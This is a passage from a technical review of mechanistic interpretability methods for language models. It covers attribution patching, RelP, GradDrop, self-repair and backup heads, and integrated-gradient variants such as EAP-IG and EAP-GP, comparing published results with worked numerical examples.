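RelP improves 23 of the 24 correlations and needs no more passes than attribution patching. The gains are largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For attention outputs, they are at most 0.03 in five models, and the correlation drops slightly in GPT-2 Small. Qwen2-7B's correlations remain low for all three components, and Gemma-2-2B has the next-lowest correlation for the residual stream. These are the two largest models in the set, so RelP may not work as well at larger scales.

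RelP's scores are also much closer to the exact effects for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which Nanda's scores had misjudged. Nanda suspected jumps between discrete token embeddings, but these can't fully explain the errors, because RelP is also a linear estimate. An early layer's output makes up a large share of the residual stream, and in the toy model that is when freezing layer normalization gives the better estimate.

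These results are hard to reconcile with those of Baroni and colleagues. In GPT-2 Small, RelP changes only the rules for normalization and activation functions, and the residual-stream correlation rises from 0.753 to 0.968. Yet removing normalization from the same model did not improve the scores. The activation rule may account for most of RelP's improvement, or the fine-tuned model may rely more heavily on its other nonlinearities. The studies also patched in opposite directions and measured agreement differently. A correlation ignores errors of scale that would increase a sum of absolute errors. Running RelP with one rule at a time would help settle this, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report results only for the two rules together.

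### Frozen normalization in circuit tracing

Researchers who trace circuits through individual neurons or learned features now commonly freeze normalization. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply RelP to Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the normalization denominators, the nonlinear factor in each activation function and the attention weights. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. RelP did better in almost all settings than integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points along a path, and it used one backward pass instead of ten. However, it brought no improvement for sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues likewise found the two methods about equal on sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M.

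RelP's advantage over plain attribution patching is less clear. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Arora and colleagues report an average of 0.08 for Llama 3.1 with both RelP and ordinary edge attribution patching, on a measure where lower is better. This doesn't support their claim that RelP is the best method on the benchmark. The test uses whole heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't contradict their results for neurons.

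*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) freezes the same three things in Pythia models, and also the subtracted mean, although subtracting the mean is already linear. In Pythia-1B, RelP and integrated gradients share 44 of their top 50 neurons. Both methods rank all 18 neurons in the final circuit in their top 35, but RelP supplied the candidates for that circuit, so its high ranking of them is weak evidence.

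Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect that a component, such as a neuron, has through a later head's queries or keys, which determine where that head attends. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that steer the name movers would lose most of their score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which scores components by denoising, also freezes the attention weights. The original RelP experiments don't have this problem, so two papers that both report "RelP scores" may be measuring different things.

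Freezing the denominator hides the effect of components that work by changing the length of the stream. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer, called "confidence neurons", have large output weights but raise or lower all the logits about equally, which alone can't change the model's prediction. But a large output lengthens the stream, so the final normalization shrinks everything else and the model becomes less confident. Baroni and colleagues ablated three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Each ablation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalization.

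Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the metric is the first entry after dividing by the norm, and a confidence neuron supplies the 4. The metric is 3/5 = 0.6. Ablating the neuron leaves (3, 0) and raises the metric to 1, so the exact effect is 0.4. The ordinary first-order score is 0.384, which is nearly right, but the score with the norm frozen is zero.

Freezing would score better here on Kramár and colleagues' distance measure, with an error of 0.40 against 0.51, because that measure counts errors in both entries, whereas this metric depends on only one. Their rule is therefore a guide to how well each method predicts the normalized stream as a whole, and the ranking can reverse on a particular metric.

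## What happens when a component's effects cancel or later layers compensate?

A head in the middle of a model can change the logits in two ways. Its direct effect comes from what it adds to the residual stream, which passes through the final normalization and output matrix. Its indirect effect comes from later heads and MLP layers, whose outputs change in response to that addition. Together these make up the exact effect. If they have opposite signs, the total can be much smaller than either part, so a modest error in one part becomes a large relative error in the total.

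### Paths with opposite effects

Suppose that patching a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.80 through a later layer. The exact effect is 0.20. Suppose also that the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 20%, as −0.96, because the indirect path runs through activation functions and softmaxes. The first-order score is then 0.04, a fifth of the exact effect, although neither path's estimate is off by more than 20%.

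Only some errors hide the component. If the gradient understates the indirect path by 20%, the score is 0.36, which verification would correct. An overstatement of 25% gives a score of zero. An overstatement of 50% gives −0.20, which has the wrong sign but the right size, so a ranking by absolute value still places the component correctly. Kramár and colleagues call these misses "brittle" because only some errors produce them. The misses can occur without saturation, because the gradient along each path can be large.

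### Removing one layer at a time

The remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path through that layer and leaves the other paths alone. GradDrop then averages the absolute scores:

GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σ |score with layer ℓ removed|,

where ℓ runs over all L layers. The divisor is L − 1 because removing the component's own layer always gives zero.

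Suppose the component from the example is in layer 1 of a three-layer model, its opposing path runs through layer 2, and layer 3 makes no difference.

| Layer removed | Direct part | Indirect part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The GradDrop score is (0 + 1.00 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52. This is 13 times the ordinary score, so the component is much harder to overlook, but it is also 2.6 times the exact effect of 0.20. With perfect estimates of both paths, GradDrop would give 0.60, which is even further from the exact effect. GradDrop therefore flags components to check but doesn't measure their effects.

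GradDrop helps less in deeper models. In a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B, the same component would score (1.00 + 34 × 0.04)/35 = 0.07, because only one pass in 36 removes the opposing path. GradDrop helps more when the cancellation is nearly complete, and would raise an ordinary score of 0.001 about thirtyfold, to 0.03. It can also lower the scores of components whose effects don't cancel, but usually not by much. If five later layers matter to a component in a 36-layer model, the component's score is still at least 30/35, or 86%, of its ordinary score.

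Kramár and colleagues tested the method using noising on the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B, with the Barcelona prompt. It greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, the researchers divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its exact effect, a ratio that is 5 in the worked example. The ratios for the three most prominent cases were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect.

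The two high ratios fit the explanation well. If the exact effect has the same sign as the direct effect, overestimating the opposing part by 23% would bring the first neuron's score to zero, and 9% would do the same for the second. The third neuron has no direct effect, so its low score needs another explanation, such as two indirect paths that oppose each other.

GradDrop runs one backward pass per layer, or 36 for Pythia-12B. Removing a layer doesn't change the gradients in the layers above it, so an implementation can store those and restart each pass at the removed layer. For L layers, this reduces the total to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 full passes, or 18.5 here, which take about as much compute as 37 forward passes. A researcher could instead verify the next 37 components in the ranking, so GradDrop is a better use of that compute only if an important component ranks below them.

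GradDrop helps less when researchers average scores over many prompts, because a near-perfect cancellation on one prompt seldom recurs on the next. Suppose a neuron's exact effect is 0.20 on each of ten prompts, and its estimated score is 0.04 on one prompt and correct on the other nine. Its average score is 0.184, so it keeps roughly its proper rank without any correction. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching for scoring neurons over a set of prompts. They also leave GradDrop out when scoring edges, since opposing paths can be separate edges, each with its own score.

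### Effects that change sign between prompts

Averaging scores over prompts can also cancel effects, so researchers usually average absolute scores. If a head raises the logit difference by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the others, its signed average is zero but its absolute average is 0.5. GradDrop can't correct this because the effects cancel across prompts, not within a single run.

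To see how common this is, Kramár and colleagues compute a cancellation ratio from the exact effects:

1 − |sum of the effects| ÷ sum of their absolute values.

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of 0.6, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.5 add up to 0.2, and their absolute values add up to 2.0, so the ratio is 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.9. The researchers report frequent cancellation across prompts, but they didn't measure how many false negatives taking absolute values prevents.

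Their formal definition of a component's true contribution takes the absolute value after averaging, while their scores take it before. By that definition, the head in the example contributes nothing, so its score of 0.5 is a false positive. The signed average is suited to finding components that consistently favour the right answer, while the absolute average is suited to finding every component involved in the task. Both can miss components that respond only to specific inputs. In a few cases, the researchers saw a component respond to only one name, and averaging over all the names makes it look unimportant.

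### Self-repair in trained models

Sometimes the opposing indirect effect comes from later components that make up for the loss of an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

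The best-known case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the three main name movers together on the clean prompt lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, but the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers still ablated, holding the backup heads at their pre-ablation outputs lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response causes part of the compensation.

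Another part of the self-repair comes from two "negative" heads in the last two layers, which reduce the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. They already reduced the right answer's logit before the ablation, and they reduce it less once the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to these two heads 39% of the self-repair that follows ablating the name movers in layer 9. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

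McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation outside this task and named it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, later layers partly made up for the loss. They also found late MLP layers that partly erase what earlier layers have written, and that erase less when an ablation leaves less to erase.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, a form of noising, and looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in several families of models. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They concluded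 that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

Nanda suggests that attention dropout may explain the backups in GPT-2, which was probably trained with it. Dropout sets attention weights to zero at random, so a model performs better in training if it has a spare head for an important job. But recent models mostly don't use dropout and still seem to have some redundancy, so this can't be the whole explanation.

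### Which compensation the gradient includes

Self-repair makes a component's exact effect smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate of that effect less accurate. Suppose a head writes a value p, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the metric is p plus the output of one later component. The table compares three kinds of later component.

| The later component writes | Exact effect, noising | Score, noising | Exact effect, denoising | Score, denoising |
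|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| −0.8p | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.6(0.5 − p) if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

A component that writes −0.8p always offsets 80% of the head's output, so the slope is constant and the score is correct in both directions. The component in the last row responds only after the head has lost half its output. The gradient on the clean prompt misses this response, so the noising score equals the head's full direct effect. Denoising starts where the response is steepest, so its score is too large and has the wrong sign.

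Erasure by later neurons can resemble the second row. In Rushing and Nanda's illustration, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one adds −0.7x, so ablating the early one lowers the logit by only 0.3x. They found that a small number of neurons often account for much of this erasure. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

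As the previous section explained, layer normalization also compensates from the start, so the gradient includes its contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

The gradient can misestimate the size of this compensation. Suppose a head's output has length 2 and is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 10. Zeroing the head shortens the stream from 10.20 to 10.00, a change of 0.20, but the gradient predicts 0.39. It therefore overestimates the rescaling by about a factor of two. If the head's output points in the same direction as the stream, the predicted shortening is exact. Rushing and Nanda suspect that outputs often align with the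 stream, particularly when a head strongly favours the correct token.

### Is compensation gradual or sudden?

Whether gradients can handle self-repair depends largely on whether later components respond steadily or only after a large change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is mostly steady and that the opposition exists before any ablation. They had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that account for slightly more than half of the logit margin between the two answers.

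They then moved the core neurons in steps from their clean values to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and sometimes beyond. At each step, they measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the correct answer. They describe this contribution by a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 on the clean prompt, 0 halfway and −1 at the counterfactual value. The constant "own" is what the later component contributes independently of the core. If γ is negative, the component works against the core, and its contribution rises as the core's signal disappears.

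Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. These lines would predict poorly if a component switched on only after a large loss, because its contribution would stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the indirect-object task also fitted a line, and all seven worked against the core.

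If the response is linear over the whole gap, the gradient on the clean prompt should include it correctly. This is an inference, since Ahmad and colleagues didn't compare gradient scores with exact effects. The evidence also covers only two tasks, and the researchers chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. Each line has so few points that some curvature could go undetected.

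The response is linear up to about the counterfactual value, then levels off. Zero ablation can go far past that value. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 2.5 on the counterfactual one, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −6. The gradient should therefore account for self-repair more accurately when patching between matched prompts than when ablating to zero. One type of ablation can also correspond to very different values of λ on different prompts, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

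Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling by normalization, much less than the earlier estimate of about 30%. Their metric is a logit difference, which is less sensitive to rescaling than a single logit. They also usually replaced an activation with one from a similar prompt, which is less likely to reduce the norm of the residual stream than removing a head's contribution.

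Backup heads seem to respond gradually in the measurements from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, although the paper calls them dormant, which suggests a sudden response. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more name movers. With only three name movers to remove, the measurements don't rule out a threshold in individual heads. Nanda points out that the backups appear to adjust their attention patterns, and attention can respond very nonlinearly (see "Why do saturated attention weights hide important queries and keys?").

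Gradient estimates can miss a head even when the compensation is steady. If later components offset 80% of its direct effect, an error of about 20% in the indirect part can hide the head, as in the first example. GradDrop helps because one of its passes removes the compensating layer and scores the head without the compensation.

### Does the gradient find backup heads?

Nanda noticed that attribution patching can give redundant heads large scores, and considers this partly "a feature not a bug". In the denoising experiments, the responses of other heads roughly cancel over the full patch but not partway through it. The exact effect is therefore small, but the slope at the start can be large and may have the wrong sign, as in the last row of the table above. A researcher looking for heads that take part in the task might want such a head flagged, even if the model can do without it.

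*Conditional Co-Ablation* runs a related test on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It compares rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | intact | 0.650 |
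| Attribution patching with GradDrop | intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in a gradient score (AtP*) | before and after removal | 0.938 |
| Growth in ablation effect | before and after removal | 0.941 |

On the intact model, the gradient is only slightly better than ablation at finding backup heads. This doesn't refute Nanda's argument, which applies best to the head whose removal the model compensates for. A backup's own score measures the effect of patching it while the name movers are still working, not how much its contribution would grow without them.

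The same paper proves that no score for single components on the intact model can always distinguish a backup from a component that never matters, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. The proposed method instead ablates every head twice, with and without the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are absent. The gradient version of this method does almost as well, so the problem in this circuit is mainly where researchers take the gradient.

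Both versions require knowing the name movers in advance. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40. The results were also weaker in a wider test that included other mechanisms. Across twelve tests, the rank correlation between how much a head's effect grew and how much it repaired averaged only 0.12.

### Which effect should the score estimate?

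Self-repair makes it unclear whether the exact effect is the right target. Edin and colleagues compare redundant components to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot and testing them one at a time makes both look innocent. Rushing and Nanda likewise ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for".

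One alternative is to measure a component's direct effect, which excludes any effect that passes through later components. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching can underrate components when later layers compensate for their loss, and that someone interested in direct effects could count these as further false negatives. But direct effects take little computation, so there is less need to approximate them. Measuring only direct effects also misses every component that works solely through later ones. For example, a component at any position before the last has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, however much the model depends on it.

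The direction of patching also changes the target. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

counting each effect as positive if the clean activation helps. Suppose the metric is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Restoring one head in the counterfactual run raises it to 2.0, while corrupting that head in the clean run lowers it only to 2.8. The denoising effect is 2.0, the noising effect is 0.2 and the interaction is −1.8. The negative interaction means that the rest of the clean run makes this head less necessary.

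In the indirect-object circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that negative interactions reduce the noising effects of the backup heads. Denoising instead misses the heads that detect a repeated name, whose effects are near zero because they need other heads to be active at the same time.

How much noising and denoising effects differ depends on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.919 when both prompts contained the same names in different roles, and 0.509 when the counterfactual prompt used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. These correlations compare exact effects, so even a perfect estimate of one effect could be a poor guide to the other.

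*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) instead uses ablation to check gradient estimates. In transformers that reverse or sort sequences, the rank correlation between gradient estimates and ablation effects was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was negative in some training runs. The gradient estimates were too high for components in early layers and too low for components in late layers. Ye calls the early components "bloats" because ablating them one at a time did little harm.

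By the exact-effect standard, these early components are false positives. But ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted, so they do matter as a group. Their high scores may partly reflect a real contribution that individual ablations miss because the components are redundant. The low scores of the late components are more clearly wrong, since ablating those components lowered accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by 36 percentage points on average, though with wide variation.

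Rushing and Nanda think self-repair often does limited practical damage. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank near the top even after a large partial repair. This argument doesn't apply to a narrow task where the repair is almost complete, such as the indirect-object task.

For the same reason, checking the exact effect can undo the advantage that Nanda sees in the gradient's error. A researcher who measures a small exact effect for a high-scoring head will normally discard the head as a false alarm. To test whether it is one, the researcher can repeat the patch while holding the later components at their original outputs. If the effect is now large, later components were compensating for the head.

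## Does averaging gradients along the way help?

Attribution patching goes wrong when the slope of the metric changes between the original activation and its replacement. An obvious remedy is to take the slope at several points along the way and average them. This technique, integrated gradients, dates from 2017, when its inventors used it to score input features such as the pixels of an image. For a patched component, the estimate from K points is

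Δ ≈ (1/K) × Σₖ g(a + tₖδ)·δ,

where g(a + tₖδ) is the gradient of the metric with the component a fraction tₖ of the way along its gap.

As K grows, the estimate approaches the exact effect, which is the average slope over the whole path. This requires the metric to be continuous along the path. A few kinks are fine because they take up none of the path's length, but a jump changes the metric without affecting the slope on either side, so the average slope does not include that change (see "Why are sparse-autoencoder features a special case?").

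### One component at a time

For the saturated attention head whose log-odds fall from 6 to −2, we can divide the path into fifths and take the slope in the middle of each. The slopes are 0.005, 0.026, 0.105, 0.240 and 0.178, which average 0.111. Multiplying this average by the change of −8 gives a predicted fall in attention weight of 0.887. The true fall is 0.878, while the slope at the clean end alone gives 0.020. Averaging the slopes at five points also works when both ends are saturated. For log-odds that rise from −6 to 6, it gives a predicted rise of 1.005. The true rise is 0.995, while the midpoint gradient alone gives 3.

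The position of the points matters when there are only a few. A common rule averages the gradient at five points spaced a fifth of the path apart, starting at the clean end and leaving out the counterfactual end. In the first example, this rule predicts a fall of 0.779, which is 11% too small.

A sharper transition needs more points. If the log-odds rise from −20 to 20, nearly all of the change in attention happens in the middle fifth of the path. The true rise in attention is 1.00, but the estimate is 2.01 with five midpoints, one of which falls in that fifth, and 0.13 with four, none of which do.

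Like the midpoint gradient, this method takes more compute than measuring the exact effect. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching gives the exact effects in 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a thirtieth of the compute.

Zhang and Wang nevertheless ran it on smaller models, as an upper bound on the accuracy other methods could reach. The table shows the top-5 error for attention heads.

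| Model and task | One gradient | Ten points per head |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 63.9% |

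The first three rows match the theory, but the others are hard to explain. The error should shrink as the number of points grows, but on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M it was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. I suspect the interpolation and the reference measurement didn't patch exactly the same thing. Zhang and Wang's second-order method, which should also converge to the exact effect, stops at almost the same errors on the two factual tasks (40.7% and 64.4%). Very sharp transitions could slow both methods down, but they probably wouldn't make both stop at nearly the same error. If the mismatch is real, much of the error that Zhang and Wang report for attribution patching on factual prompts doesn't come from linearization.

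### Moving many components at once

To save compute, practical methods move many components together, so that all of them can share each gradient. This changes what the scores measure.

| What moves gradually | Runs for K points | What the scores converge to |
|---|---|---|
| One component's activation | K per component | that component's exact effect |
| All the activations in a layer | K per layer | shares of the effect of patching the whole layer |
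| The input embeddings | K in total | neither of these, in general |

Suppose the metric is M = qk, where q and k are components in the same layer. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Noising either component alone lowers the metric by 1, and denoising either alone does nothing. The gradient for q is k, which averages ½ as both components move together from clean to counterfactual, so q scores −½, and by symmetry so does k. The scores add up to −1, the correct effect of patching both, but neither score matches the effect of noising or denoising that component alone. Averaging over more points along the path doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the interaction between the components.

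Interpolating the input embeddings takes the least compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced this version as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at each component's input. An edge's score is this average multiplied by the difference in the earlier component's output between the two prompts. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many components or edges the model has. Zhang and Wang found that EAP-IG took about three times as long as ordinary edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small.

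Researchers don't use the name EAP-IG consistently. Zhang and Wang describe it as setting every component's activation to a blend at the same time. Hanna and colleagues tested a procedure of that kind from another group's software, and it found less faithful circuits than their own EAP-IG on five of six tasks. A layer-by-layer version, which Marks and colleagues developed for circuits of learned features, did about as well as Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG but took longer.

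*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out a further problem with interpolating the inputs. Even if the embeddings change at a constant rate, the activations inside the model don't. EAP-IG gives every gradient equal weight, including gradients from parts of the path where the activation hardly changed.

For example, let x be the fraction of the path that the input has moved along. One component's activation is a = x², another's is b = x, and the metric is M = a² + 0.9b. As x goes from 0 to 1, a contributes 1 to the change in the metric and b contributes 0.9. But the gradient of M with respect to a is 2a = 2x², which averages only ⅔ over the path.

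| Component | Exact effect | EAP-IG score | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

EAP-IG therefore ranks the two components in the wrong order. Conductance, the alternative that Wu and colleagues adopt, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step:

conductance = Σₖ gₖ·(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

Conductance needs about the same number of runs as EAP-IG. Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate functions, one for each component, conductance always ranks the components correctly, while EAP-IG sometimes does not. This is the easy case, because the components don't interact. In the product example above, where they do, conductance still gives each component −½.

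### How well EAP-IG works

EAP-IG can use metrics that attribution patching can't, such as the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. This divergence has zero gradient on the clean run, but not on blended inputs.

Suppose the model chooses between two names and gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Patching lowers this to 0.5, which makes the divergence 0.37. The gradient at the clean end predicts no change. Averaging the gradients at five points gives an estimate of 0.28, even though one of the points is the clean end and contributes nothing.

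Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, patching by noising. They scored all 32,491 edges and built circuits from the highest-scoring ones. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they gave every edge outside it its counterfactual activation. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit then performs as well as the whole model, and 0 if it does no better than the model on the counterfactual prompt. They also built circuits from exact effects.

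| Task | One gradient compared with EAP-IG |
|---|---|
| Indirect object | both level off near 0.6; exact effects give over 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | both reach over 0.8 |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher for small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | one gradient fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category of a word | EAP-IG (with KL divergence) reaches 1 at 2,000 edges; one gradient is about halfway there |

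The failure on subject–verb agreement came largely from missing one edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. Without that edge, many heads in the circuit had no input from the prompt, so Hanna and colleagues' procedure removed them. In the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, this removed everything. EAP-IG gave the edge a high score.

The individual scores improved less than the circuits. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, higher than the scores from a single gradient. But the average error was only slightly smaller, and the rank correlation over all edges was worse. EAP-IG matched the exact ranking better only for roughly the top 50 edges. Averaging seems to have corrected a few large errors near the top of the ranking and left most of the others uncorrected.

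EAP-IG found unfaithful circuits for the greater-than task when it averaged gradients at only two points, but anything from 3 to 50 points gave similar results. Hanna and colleagues settled on five, although the usual advice for integrated gradients is 20 to 300. They suggest that fewer points were enough because the two prompts may be much closer together than an image and a blank screen, or because circuit finding may not need an accurate integral.

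Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler method that averages only two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the counterfactual prompt. It did nearly as well as EAP-IG, which was better only on subject–verb agreement. Averaging the gradients at the two ends misses any component that is saturated at both, as in the path from −6 to 6. Either few components that mattered for these tasks were saturated at both ends, or the circuits stayed faithful without them.

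### Blended inputs and flat stretches

Using only the two real prompts also avoids inputs that don't occur in normal use. An embedding halfway between "John" and "Mary" isn't the embedding of any word, and the model's behaviour there may be unrepresentative. That behaviour determines how much of the total is attributed to each component when several move together, though it has no effect in the limit if only one moves, because the integral then depends only on the metric's values at the two ends.

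The path can matter a lot in image classifiers. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) tested Inception-v3 by moving gradually from a blank image to a real one. On average, 90% of the rise in the correct class's logit came in the first 28% of the path, but the vector of pixel scores from the remaining 72% was about two and a half times as long. In that later stretch, individual pixels collected large, noisy scores, but the positive and negative scores largely cancelled, so the output stayed nearly flat. Leaving out this stretch improved the pixel ranking's score on an ablation test from 0.249 to 0.284.

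In language models, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, describe flat stretches of the path where the gradients nearly vanish. For an edge in the indirect-object task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They argue that this distorts EAP-IG's scores, which I think is only partly right. A near-zero gradient is correct where the metric doesn't respond to a component, because that stretch should add nothing to the integral. The problem is that points in flat stretches leave fewer for the part where the metric changes, which matters when there are only five points in total.

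EAP-GP builds its path one step at a time. At each point, it steps in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the counterfactual prompt. It then averages the gradients from all the points it visited and multiplies the average by the original gap.

This score is no longer an integral along the path, because it multiplies each gradient by the straight gap between the path's ends. On a curved path, each gradient should be multiplied by its own step, as in conductance. The update rule makes every step one unit long, so five steps may stop short of the counterfactual activation or overshoot it. More steps therefore may not bring the score closer to the exact effect. The rule also doesn't keep the path near activations that the model normally produces.

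The circuits were still often better. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 Small after removing 97.5% of the edges.

| Task | One gradient | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 57% | 62% | 80% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76% | 85% | 96% |
| Category of a word | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| Country of a capital city | 61% | 92% | 94% |
| Gender bias in pronouns | 90% | 91% | 91% |
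| Greater-than | 96% | 99% | 99% |

EAP-GP's advantage on the indirect-object task depends on the size of the circuit and the model. With 99% of the edges removed, EAP-IG led by 43% to 41%. In GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP's largest lead on this task was under three points. On greater-than, EAP-GP is two points ahead of EAP-IG in one of the paper's tables but half a point behind in another, for the same model and circuit size.

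EAP-GP took 232 seconds on the indirect-object task, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for a single gradient. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the better circuits, since Hanna and colleagues found little benefit from using more points on a straight path. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits worse, which they attribute partly to oscillation near the counterfactual end of the path. They tested the circuits but not the accuracy of individual scores, so EAP-GP may find better circuits without estimating exact effects more accurately.

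### How much the results vary

An average over prompts is useful only if a different set of prompts would give a similar answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that even the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half the mean. For estimates from ordinary edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the gradient adds variation of its own.

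They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on different sets of prompts in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 when they resampled one dataset with replacement, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

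The low first figure is puzzling, because resampling should cause about as much variation as drawing a new dataset of the same size. The experiments probably differed in some other way. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of the resampled prompts, but only 22% of the newly generated ones.

Many of the circuits were also tiny, which makes the index sensitive to small changes. One EAP-IG circuit on that task had seven edges, and two circuits of that size that share five edges have an index of 5/9, or 0.56.

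Whether we interpolate inputs or activations can matter more than which prompts we sample. The sizes below come from Méloux and colleagues, and I calculated the number of shared edges from their Jaccard indices.

| Model and task | Edges, inputs interpolated | Edges, activations interpolated | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 20 | 5 | 1 |
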